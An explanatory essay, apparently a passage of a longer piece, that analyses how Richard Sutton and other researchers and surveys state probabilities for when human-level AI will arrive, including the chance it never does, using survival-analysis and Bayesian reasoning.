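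Replacing "never" with a very distant date doesn't make the average meaningful, because the result depends almost entirely on the date chosen, which has nothing to do with Sutton's opinion. Entering Sutton's "never" as the year 10,000 adds about 800 years to the average wait, while entering it as the year 1,000,000 adds almost 100,000.

But an average wait can be infinite even when the event is certain to happen. On a fair wheel with no green pockets, the gambler would be certain to get a dollar ahead eventually. Her average stay would still be infinite, according to a calculation in the University of Auckland notes, because very long losing runs are rare but long enough to dominate the average. Her median stay would be a single spin.

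The median is more robust because it depends only on when *F* reaches 50%, not on how the remaining probability is divided between "late" and "never". A median year exists if the chance of never is below 50%. A forecaster who puts that chance at 60% has no median year, even with a firm opinion about when human-level AI would arrive if it did.

### One median, several opinions

The median doesn't depend on that division, so people can give the same median and still disagree about a great deal. The table compares Sutton with two invented forecasters who also give 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, but put the chance of never at 0% and 40%.

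| Chance of never | Arrival after 2040 | By 2040, if it ever arrives | Median year, if it ever arrives | Chance of never, if nothing has arrived by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 2040 | 0% |
| 10% (Sutton) | 40% | 55.6% | 2038 | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 83.3% | 2032 | 80% |

The forecaster in the bottom row thinks human-level AI will come fairly soon or not at all. Of the three, this forecaster is the most sceptical that it will ever arrive. But if a survey asked all three when it will arrive, assuming it does, the same forecaster would give the earliest date and seem the most optimistic.

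Assuming that human-level AI eventually arrives, the probability that it does so by a given year is *F* divided by the probability of eventual arrival, which is 0.90 for Sutton. His conditional median is therefore the year in which *F* reaches 45%, half of 90%. *F* is 25% at the end of 2030. If it rises in a straight line to 50% at the end of 2040, it gains 2.5 points a year and reaches 45% at the end of 2038.

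The straight line is an assumption, since Sutton gave no figures between 2030 and 2040. His conditional median would be several years earlier if he expected most of those 25 points to fall in the early 2030s, and 2039 or 2040 if he expected them in the late 2030s.

An average can exist if it leaves out the cases where the event never happens. On the roulette wheel, the gamblers who get ahead take 19 spins on average. Medical researchers use a similar figure. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) compares two groups of patients by the average time to an event, such as a relapse, among only those who will eventually have it. Even this average can't be calculated for Sutton's estimate, because he did not say how the 40% after 2040 is spread across the years.

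### Patients who never relapse

Medicine has had to deal with "never" for decades. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long it takes for something to happen, traditionally assumed that every patient would have the event in the end. A cure model allows for some who won't. Such models date from the 1940s, according to Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*. In the version known as the mixture cure model, *p* is the share of patients who will relapse sooner or later, and the share who have not relapsed by time *t* is

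*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* · *S*ᵤ(*t*)

Here *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share still free of relapse among the patients who will eventually relapse. For Sutton's estimate, the arrival of human-level AI replaces relapse, and *p* is 0.9. By the end of 2040, *S*ᵤ is 1 − 0.556 = 0.444, so *S* is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.444 = 0.50, which matches Sutton's estimate.

A chance of never can arise even if no patient is immune, as long as the risk fades quickly enough. *Regression modeling for cure factors on uterine cancer data* (2025) uses a distribution with this property, the defective Gompertz, in which the rate of new events at time *t* is *μ*e^(*αt*). If *α* is negative, the rate shrinks towards zero and a share e^(*μ*/*α*) of the patients never have the event.

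The same formula applies to a ban on human-level AI if the ban becomes less likely to collapse the longer it lasts. If the risk of collapse started at 3% a year and fell by about 5% of its value each year, the ban would have about a 55% chance of lasting forever (e^(−0.03/0.05)).

Doctors can try to measure the share of patients who are cured. They plot the share who have not yet relapsed and look for a plateau, where the curve stops falling. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues did this for one arm of a leukaemia trial with up to 7.3 years of follow-up, counting relapse, death and failure of the initial treatment as events. The curve levelled off, with no events for more than a year before follow-up ended. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling.

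For a reliable estimate, doctors have to follow patients for longer than any uncured patient could take to relapse. Otherwise a patient who is well at the end may be cured or may relapse later, and the data don't show which. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe one check, which is to divide *S*ᵤ by *S* at the end of follow-up. Its inventors recommend a result below 0.05. On Sutton's figures, the ratio in 2040 would be 0.444/0.5, or 0.89. So even someone who could rerun history a thousand times and watch each run until 2040 could not use the results to reliably estimate the chance that human-level AI never arrives.

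Formal tests can also find a plateau that isn't there. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients whose risk rose and fell in waves, and ended each patient's follow-up during a quiet spell. The standard tests indicated that some patients were cured and that follow-up had been long enough, and a cure model put the cured share at about 55%. When Putter and Andersen extended follow-up to the next quiet spell, the estimate fell to 25%. The correct figure was zero, because every simulated patient would eventually have had the event. They concede that the example looks contrived, but argue that "nothing is known beyond the last time of censoring", which is when observation ends.

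A long lull in AI research could similarly mislead people, who would have only one history to look at. Sutton could not have derived his 10% from a record of arrivals, so he must have based it on his reasons for thinking that people might fail.

### What waiting does to the odds

Each year without human-level AI makes "never" more probable, though it can't show that "never" is true. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) examines the general problem of looking for something that may not be there. In one example, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, with a 10% chance for each of the eight drawers. If seven drawers turn out to be empty, the letter must be either in the last drawer, which had a 10% chance at the start, or outside the desk, which had a 20% chance. The chance that it is in the desk has therefore dropped from 80%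 to 10/30, or about 33%.

According to *An inflection point for probability estimates*, many people asked about this desk thought the chance would still be 80%, even though they had some education in probability. They seem to have treated the 80% as a fixed property of the desk. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the search is becoming pointless. The chance that the next drawer contains the letter has risen from 10% to 33%, because fewer places are left. Falk and colleagues stress that the overall chance of success falls while the chance on the next try rises.

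Years without human-level AI are like empty drawers. If it has not arrived by date *t*, and nobody has learned anything else, then

chance of never, given no arrival by *t* = (original chance of never) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

Sutton's figures give:

- at the end of 2030: 0.10 / 0.75 ≈ 13.3%
- at the end of 2040: 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

His doubts about eventual arrival would therefore grow slowly, while the short-term odds would improve. After 25 years of waiting, he should still give an 80% chance that it will arrive later. In January 2015, the chance of arrival within ten years was at most 25%, since he gave only 25% to the whole period up to 2030. If it still hadn't arrived at the end of 2030, the chance for the next ten years would be 25/75, or 33%.

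The calculation depends on agreement that nothing has arrived. Jensen Huang, who thinks that AGI is already here, would have nothing to update.

The 13.3% also depends on the assumption that people who reach the end of 2030 have learned nothing else, and Sutton's reason for "never" makes that doubtful. Putter and Andersen criticise cure models on related grounds, because many patients who never relapse die of something else first, without having been cured. Statisticians call this a competing risk. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone-marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. A cure model estimated that 87% of the patients over 30 were cured, compared with 84% of the younger ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Putter and Andersen think it more plausible that the older patients were no more likely to be cured and more often died before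 they could relapse.

Sutton's main exception was that humanity might destroy itself first, which is a competing risk. Suppose that 3 of his 10 points for never were for a catastrophe before the end of 2030, an invented but not outlandish number. If 2030 ended with neither human-level AI nor a catastrophe, those 3 points and the 25 for early arrival would be gone. Of the 72 that remained, 7 would be for never, so the chance of never would fall slightly, from 10% to 9.7%. The 13.3% is right only if all 10 points stand for things that surviving to the end of 2030 would not rule out, such as impossibility or a later disaster.

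How much a failure to arrive should count also depends on how soon the forecaster expected success. Tom Davidson gave an extreme case in the online discussion of Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. He was estimating the chance of AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, and deliberately ignored what AI research had achieved. His calculation treats stretches of research since the field began in 1956 as trials that might succeed. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a fuller account of the same work, explains that the chance of success on the first trial corresponds roughly to how easy AGI seemed before anyone had failed.

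Davidson supposed that someone began with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and used Laplace's rule for the other 80%, which gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. That person would have expected AGI almost at once, so the decades of failure would be strong evidence that it is impossible. By 2020 the chance that AGI is impossible would have risen from 20% to 92%. If the first trial had a 1 in 100 chance of success instead, the chance that AGI is impossible would have risen only to 29%.

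The person who was less hopeful in 1956 also ends up giving AGI a higher chance of arriving soon. Davidson calculated a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036 for that person, and 1.6% for the one who had expected it immediately. These figures are not useful as forecasts now because they ignore everything AI systems can do, but the effect they illustrate matters for Sutton's odds.

### The unchanged odds of 2025

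In March 2025, BetaKit reported the same odds from Sutton that he had given in January 2015. Human-level AI had not arrived in the intervening ten years, and he had presumably assigned some of his original 25% to that period. How much should his odds have changed?

If *x* is the probability Sutton originally gave to arrival before 2025, the updated chance of arrival is (0.25 − *x*) / (1 − *x*) by 2030 and (0.50 − *x*) / (1 − *x*) by 2040. The chance of never becomes 0.10 / (1 − *x*). Sutton didn't give a figure for 2025, so *x* is a guess. If he spread his 25% evenly over the 15 years from 2015 to 2030, two-thirds of it, or 16.7%, would fall before 2025. (Counting to the end of 2030 makes it 16 years and changes the results by about a percentage point.) If he instead expected little in the first ten years, he might have given them only 5%.

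| | By 2030 | By 2040 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton in January 2015 | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Updated for non-arrival by 2025, if *x* was 16.7% | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| Updated for non-arrival by 2025, if *x* was 5% | 21% | 47% | 10.5% |
| Sutton in March 2025 | 25% | 50% | not reported |

If he had spread the probability evenly, non-arrival alone should have cut his estimate for 2030 from 25% to 10%. To get back to 25%, he would have needed news that was three times as likely if human-level AI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, and that left the relative odds of all the later outcomes unchanged. With an *x* of 5%, the news would have needed to be only 1.25 times as likely.

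A factor of three over a decade is a modest requirement, and computer Go provided one piece of good news. In the 2015 talk, Sutton showed a chart of progress in the game, with a note that the trend pointed to a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017. It was trained partly by reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field. Reaching a milestone eight or nine years early is a reason to shorten other estimates, although it is debatable how relevant success at a board game is to the full range of human abilities.

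Cheaper computing power, which BetaKit mentions alongside the odds, is a weaker candidate. Sutton already expected it in 2015, when he showed Moravec's charts, so he shouldn't change his estimate just because the trend continued as predicted.

Those charts might instead explain why he had expected little before 2025. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about tenfold every five years. Someone who had no idea how many tenfold increases human-level AI would take might treat each of the next several as equally likely to be the last one needed, but that would spread the probability evenly over the years from the start. For *x* to be 5%, Sutton would have had to think that the two increases between 2015 and 2025 would probably not be enough, and then give 20 percentage points to the third.

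His figures do lean somewhat towards later years. The simplest model in D'Onofrio and colleagues assumes a fixed chance that the event never happens and, if it is going to happen, the same chance of its happening in each period. With a 10% chance of never and a 25% chance by 2030, this model gives only 38% by 2040, whereas he gave 50%. So he must have thought the yearly chance would rise at some point.

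But non-arrival still matters if the lean is only gentle. The updated odds round to 25% and 50%, to the nearest five points, only if *x* is at most about 3%. That would leave 22 points for the five years from 2025 to 2030, or 4.4 a year, up from an average of 0.3 a year in the preceding decade. The rate would then drop to 2.5 a year in the 2030s. This is possible, but he would have to believe that arrival was especially likely in the late 2020s, and he gave no sign of believing that.

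He may also not have revised anything. "One in four by 2030, 50/50 by 2040" is easy to remember, and a researcher who had given the same answer for ten years might repeat it to a reporter without recalculating. In 2015 those figures meant a 25% chance of arrival within 15 years, but in 2025 the same figures meant a 50% chance. Someone who had deliberately doubled his 15-year odds would probably have mentioned it, which is some reason to suspect repetition, though a short news article might easily have left it out.

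Three numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A new figure for "never" would hardly help, since non-arrival raises it only from 10% to between 10.5% and 12% in these examples. Sutton's original estimate for 2025 would be more useful. If he had put it at 15%, his later odds would be evidence that the intervening decade had encouraged him, but if he had put it at 2%, they would be almost exactly what one would expect from the passage of time.

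## How other researchers have stated their estimates

One of the three estimates Sutton gave in 2015 was the chance that human-level AI never arrives. Other forecasters nearly always leave that number out, so readers have to infer it from what they did provide, such as a single year, a year by which they consider the odds even, or a list of dates and percentages.

One rule covers most of these cases. A cumulative probability can't fall as time passes, so whatever a forecaster has assigned to arrival by the last date mentioned is unavailable for "never":

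chance of never ≤ 1 − *F*(last date mentioned)

In 2023, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave an 80% chance of human-level AI within 13 years, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* This implies a chance of between zero and 20% that it never arrives, because the remaining 20% also covers arrival at any later date.

### A single year

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 2022 Elon Musk said AGI would arrive by 2029. Both statements appear in *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page that collects such predictions, and neither includes a probability. Although both literally rule out "never", people who name a year seldom mean they are certain of it, so a reader learns almost nothing about their doubts.

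Gary Marcus answered Musk by challenging him to a $100,000 bet. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson describes an older bet in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009), his history of the field. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000 on the claim that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to convince people in conversation that it is human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. Someone who bets at even odds presumably thinks his own side is at least 50% likely. But Kapor wins whether a computer first passes after 2029 or none ever does, so the bet doesn't show which he expects.

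Nilsson thought that researchers would achieve human-level AI, by which he meant knowing how to build machines that can do what employers now pay people to do. He declined to name a year and gave no probability, saying only that it would "probably" happen this century. He was confident that it would happen but less sure when, a distinction that most numerical estimates don't make.

A prominent year can mislead readers even when its forecasters thought in probabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a very rapid takeoff in AI. When they started writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. By the time they finished, his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, but they kept the year rather than rewrite a nearly complete draft. Many news outlets then reported 2027 as a firm prediction.

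### A year with even odds

The technology writer Martin Ford asked the researchers he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) to name the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks reports in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that the average answer was 2099. Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and Brooks said 2200.

A researcher who names a year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving could put the chance that it never arrives anywhere from 0 to 50%. Brooks could have thought that AGI was certain to arrive eventually, or that it would probably never arrive if people hadn't built it by the early 2200s.

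The average would have left out anyone who answered "never", because they would have had no year to contribute. It is also sensitive to a single distant date. Brooks later wished he had said 2300 and began using that year in his talks. If he had given Ford that year, his answer alone would have raised the average from 2099 to about 2105. Without his answer, the average would have been 2093.

Brooks used driverless cars to argue for late dates. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive, so AGI cannot arrive before cars that can drive anywhere unaided. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project, expected such cars to appear on the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that the experts in Ford's book were wildly optimistic on average.

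A reader of Brooks's blog objected that Urmson also expected small-scale deployments within five years, so the 30 to 50 years described how long the cars would take to spread. Brooks replied that the early deployments would work only in restricted areas and so would not be fully autonomous. That is a fair point about the early cars, but how fast a technology spreads also depends on cost, regulation and how often people replace their vehicles. Even if Urmson's range did measure the cars' ability, it would only show that AGI was unlikely before about 2050 or 2070, which leaves at least 230 years before 2300 unexplained.

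By 2025, a forecaster could be considered conservative with a much earlier median than before. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster whom others cite as an example of long timelines, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

### Dates at 10%, 50% and 90%

Asking for three dates reveals more, particularly if the last is for a 90% chance. Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers such a question as part of informal interviews for a community blog. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints his message. He asked for the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable political and economic development and no global catastrophe that halted progress. An earlier version of the question referred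 simply to "human-level machine intelligence".

Nilsson had refused to give a date in his book. He later changed the event to one he could forecast, AI that performs around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do, and gave the dates 2030, 2050 and 2100. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide, identifies Kruel's interviews as the source of the Nilsson quotation in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Nilsson died in 2019, so these dates are probably best read as what one of the field's founders thought before the rise of deep learning.

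Nilsson's last date, 2100, leaves at most a 10% chance of "never", but only on Kruel's assumptions. If Nilsson had also given those assumptions a 10% chance of failing, the chance of "never" could have been as high as 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%. He had written in his book that people would achieve human-level AI. Taken literally, this means the remaining 10% all falls after 2100, but people also say "I think we'll indeed achieve it" when they are 95% sure.

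A forecaster who seriously doubts that human-level AI will ever arrive cannot fully answer Kruel's question, because the third date it asks for is the year by which arrival is 90% likely. Someone who put the chance of impossibility at 20% would have had to leave that date blank. Sutton's cumulative probability approaches 90% but never reaches it, so he too would have had no third date without Kruel's assumptions. With them he probably could have given one, because they exclude catastrophe, which seems to account for most of his remaining 10%.

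Many of Kruel's experts did leave something blank. He interviewed 37 people, and only 20 gave all three dates, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Those medians exclude the other 17, whose reasons for not giving full answers varied. Kruel published Nilsson's replies together with those of three other computer scientists, none of whom named a year:

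- David Plaisted had no idea how long it would take, and observed that it always comes later than people expect.
- Hector Levesque also had no idea, and thought that too many factors were involved besides war and disaster.
- Peter Bentley called human-level intelligence a "largely meaningless phrase".

Bentley objects to the event itself, so no set of dates could have expressed his view. Plaisted and Levesque may have thought that human-level AI might never arrive, or they may have thought it certain to arrive but impossible to date. Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who never replied.

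### Shane Legg's estimate in several forms

Legg has stated much the same forecast in many forms, and comparing them shows what each leaves out. For ten years he predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and added that sceptics would deny it when it happened, which makes the forecast rather hard to prove wrong. His blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) replaced the single year with a probability distribution. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled it later. He put 90% on 2018 to 2036.

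He reasoned that supercomputers would perform about 10²⁰ calculations per second before 2030, so computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle. The right algorithms were still missing. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how reinforcement learning works in the brain. The cortex was the harder problem, but he guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill its role within ten years.

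In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman questioned how Legg could be 90% confident in such a short period when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted his sample might be biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which he didn't expect to help much. That is a reason for Legg to trust his own field more, but it hardly justifies leaving only 10% for everything outside an 18-year window, including "never".

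Legg also gave an average date. An estimate that includes any chance of never has no average date, so he must have either ruled that outcome out or set it aside. At the end of 2011 he said he was assuming that nothing "crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war, which set aside some of the chance of never. By then he was describing his estimate as a log-normal distribution, which rises fairly quickly to a peak and falls more slowly. He kept the mode at 2025 and the average at 2028. A log-normal distribution assigns all of its probability to actual dates, leaving none for never.

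At around the same time, Legg answered Kruel's question with 2018, 2028 and 2050, which don't fit his curve. If the curve starts in 2010, its mode is 15 years away and its average is 18. In a log-normal distribution, the average divided by the mode is e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures how spread out the curve is. This gives a σ of about 0.35 and a median of about 2027. The probability of a date after 2050 is then less than 1%, but Legg had told Kruel 10%.

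He probably chose the log-normal because it matched his central estimates, without paying much attention to its tail. Taken literally, the curve puts the chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by 2050 at less than a tenth of what he believed.

His current view is similar. In December 2025 he said "minimal AGI", presumably the lowest of his three levels of AGI, was one to five years away and probably about two, according to Frontier Voices, an archive of statements by prominent people in AI. The archive also attributes to him a 2009 estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. But in the 2009 post, 2028 was an average, and the event was "roughly human level AGI". Confusing the average with a median changes the date by only about a year. It matters more for the chance that AGI never arrives, because a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 is compatible with a 50% chance that it never does.

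### Percentages for fixed dates

Other forecasters choose dates and give a probability for each, as Sutton did for 2030 and 2040. In *The Odds On AI* (2015), the physicist Anthony Aguirre gave general-purpose AI about a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten years and about a 10% chance in the next thirty. He meant AI that can form abstract concepts from experience, reason and plan with them, and act on the results.

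Aguirre suspected that producing such a system would take nearly as much computation as evolution had needed to produce human intelligence, an amount that would be out of reach for many decades. Bentley had similarly told Kruel that an artificial brain would need an evolutionary history like ours to resemble ours, but he gave no dates. Aguirre calculated his estimates by multiplying the probability that his analysis was wrong by a probability more typical of AI experts. For example, if he assumed that experts gave a 50% chance within thirty years, his own estimate of 10% would imply a 20% chance that he was wrong.

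This account is unusually open about where the number came from and what it depends on. If his analysis was right, the calculation allows no chance of AGI by 2045. The remaining 90% covers both later arrival and "never", but he probably had later arrival mostly in mind, since he wrote of a shortage of computation lasting decades, not forever.

An estimate for fixed dates reveals more about the chance of "never" when its last date is later. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave AI that could automate scientific and technological progress a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. That leaves up to about a third for "never". In 2022 Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and 99% by 2100, which leaves at most 1%. Because both estimates extend to 2100, readers can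 see that the two men disagreed about the long run as well as the next few decades.

Recent estimates often cover a much shorter period. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his estimates imply about a 43% chance of it happening in 2028 if it hasn't happened before then (30/70). The remaining 40% covers both 2029 onward and the possibility that it never happens.

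Clark's figures look far more optimistic than Sutton's 25% by 2030, and Clark probably is more optimistic, but one person could hold both estimates without contradiction. An AI system could conceivably build its successor while remaining worse than people at many other things, and Sutton also requires that people understand the principles of what they have built.

### Whole curves

Kokotajlo has published a curve that assigns a probability to each year. As of 2026, it covered the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027. The curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he did not reach 90% until some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the US presidential term under way in 2026, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24%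 later.

With a curve like this, a reader can find the probability for any period without guessing how to fill the gaps between dates. The curve also gives the probability of "never", but only if the forecaster says what happens past the edge of the graph. For superintelligence, a higher bar, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Someone who doesn't reach 90% until 2195 must think progress could stall for a very long time, but those dates don't show how much of the last 10% is for the 23rd century and how much is for "never".

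Toby Ord's curve for transformative AI also doesn't give a separate probability that it never arrives. His median was 2038, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about a century. Sutton's estimate is less detailed about timing than any of these, but it does include a probability that human-level AI never arrives.

### What the sceptics forecast

Well-known sceptics mostly dispute a method or a date rather than estimate the chance that human-level AI never arrives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). But as Meta's chief AI scientist, he had said that reaching human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. The main part of that forecast is earlier than Sutton's median of 2040.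 Marcus offered to bet against AGI arriving by 2029 and denies that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, but neither position implies a view about 2060.

The table compares these estimates with Sutton's. Where someone gave no figure for "never", the last column shows the highest probability consistent with their stated numbers.

| Person | Date | Event | Stated numbers | Stated conditions | Is "never" addressed? |
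|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | 2015 | People understand intelligence well enough to create their equals | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | None | Yes: 10% |
| Nilsson | 2009 | Machines that can do the work people do for pay | "Probably" this century | None | In words: he expected success |
| Nilsson, to Kruel | 2011–12 | AI that does about 80% of jobs as well as people | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 | No catastrophe, favourable politics and economy | No: at most 10% on those conditions |
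| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, average 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | None in the post | No: the average leaves no room for it |
| Legg, to Kruel | About 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | As for Nilsson | No: at most 10% on those conditions |
| Legg | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | One to five years, probably two | None reported | No |
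| Aguirre | 2015 | General-purpose AI that forms concepts, plans and acts | 1% in ten years, 10% in thirty | None | No: at most 90% |
| Brooks | 2018, revised by 2019 | AGI | 2200, later 2300 | None reported | No: at most 50% |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | AI that automates scientific and technological progress | Over 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 | None reported | No: at most a third |
| Leahy | 2022 | AGI | 50% by 2030, 99% by 2100 | None reported | No: at most 1% |
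| Marcus | 2022 | AGI by 2029 | Offered to bet $100,000 against it | None reported | No |
| LeCun | While at Meta | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, with a long tail | None reported | No |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% after 2050 | None reported | No: at most 10% |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of progress | 10% in 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% in 100 years | None reported | No: at most 10% |
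| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor unaided | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None reported | No: at most 40% |

Sutton is the only person in the table who gives a probability that human-level AI will never arrive, and none of the estimates from 2025 or 2026 include one. Some researchers may consider that probability negligible. Others have little use for it because they forecast in order to plan. Ord, for example, wants to know how long people have to prepare, and someone choosing a project today would plan much the same way whether human-level AI arrives in 2150 or never.

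A figure for "never" would also be hard to interpret for some events that forecasters now prefer. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each gave a probability curve for when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord avoids that event because the last 1% might be jobs that people keep for legal responsibility or personal relationships. A forecaster could give a 10% chance that AI never replaces 99% of those jobs, the same figure as Sutton's, only because they expect that some contracts will always need a person's signature.

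## How expert surveys ask about and count "never"

If 41% of the experts in a survey answer "never", that figure is the share of people who chose the answer, not the probability that experts give to human-level AI never arriving. It also doesn't show how sure any of them are. If a hundred researchers all share Sutton's estimate of a 10% chance of never, and each has to choose either a period of years or "never", none of them will choose "never", because 10% is too low to make it anyone's best answer. The results won't show their doubt. If instead ten of the hundred are certain that human-level AI will never arrive and the other ninety are certain it will, 10% will choose "never", even though the average chance of never is 10% in both groups.

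### Votes for "never"

The 41% is a real result from AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006. The organisers put multiple-choice questions to the participants, who voted with wireless handsets. They included everyone still living who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians. The organisers did not publish the votes, but Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, printed a selection. Three of the questions offered "never" as an answer:

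| The earliest date at which... | People answering | Chose "never" |
|---|---|---|
| machines will be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 50 (41%) |
| people will understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought | 89 | 19 (21%) |
| people will understand the brain's architecture well enough to do the same | 110 | 15 (14%) |

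The first question had five options. Someone who chose the most probable one may have given it barely more than 20%, so the 50 people who chose "never" could have given it anywhere from about 20% to 100%. The other 73 could have given "never" as much as 50%, if they thought the option they chose was at least as likely. The average probability of "never" among all 123 could therefore have been as low as 8% or as high as 70%.

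The wording evidently mattered too. The first question drew more "never" votes than the other two, although people who understood the brain well enough to simulate human thought could presumably do so. Fewer people answered the second and third questions, but that can't explain the whole difference. If the 110 who answered the third had all answered the first, at least 22 people thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence but that people would one day know enough to simulate human thought. Those views are compatible if "every other aspect" includes something beyond thought, such as emotion. Sutton's estimate concerns understanding, so the second question is the closest to it, and the share answering "never" to that question was half as large.

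A more recent poll found far fewer people who rule out success. In October 2026 the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to papers about it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that four of them (3.9%) answered that AGI cannot be achieved. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Another 22.3% thought AGI already exists.

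Some of the fall from 41% to 3.9% probably reflects what AI systems have learned to do since 2006. But the later survey also used a definition that is much easier to meet, a wide range of intellectual tasks rather than every aspect of human intelligence. Its "cannot be achieved" option is also narrower than "never", since someone who expects a war or a permanent ban to stop the research could still think AGI is achievable.

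An older poll had no visible "never" option. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to develop computers with intelligence at adult human level. In Müller and Bostrom's reproduction of his graph, 1% chose 10 years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. The remaining 38% may have skipped the question or rejected every date, but Michie doesn't explain the gap in his short account.

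### A box beside each percentage

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, in 2012 and 2013, comes much closer to measuring the chance of never. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as one that can "carry out most human professions at ...". They asked respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of existing. For each percentage, respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

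The survey received 170 responses. The median years given for human-level AI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Two people ticked "never" for the 10% chance (1.2% of responses), seven for the 50% chance (4.1%) and 28 for the 90% chance (16.5%).

None of these percentages is a chance of never, but the ticks do put limits on it. Someone who ticks "never" at the 90% mark thinks the cumulative probability will never reach 90%, and so gives at least 10% to never. A tick at the 50% mark means at least 50%, and a tick at the 10% mark means at least 90%. Assume that all 170 answered every part of the question, and that anyone who ticked "never" at one mark also ticked it at the higher ones. The responses then fall into four groups:

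| Answer | Responses | Implied chance of never |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" at 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 90 to 100% |
| A year at 10%, "never" at 50% and 90% | 5 | 50 to 90% |
| A year at 10% and 50%, "never" at 90% | 21 | 10 to 50% |
| A year at every mark | 142 | 0 to 10% |

Taking the bottom of every range gives the lowest possible average, and taking the top gives the highest:

- lowest: (2 × 90 + 5 × 50 + 21 × 10 + 142 × 0) / 170 ≈ 3.8%
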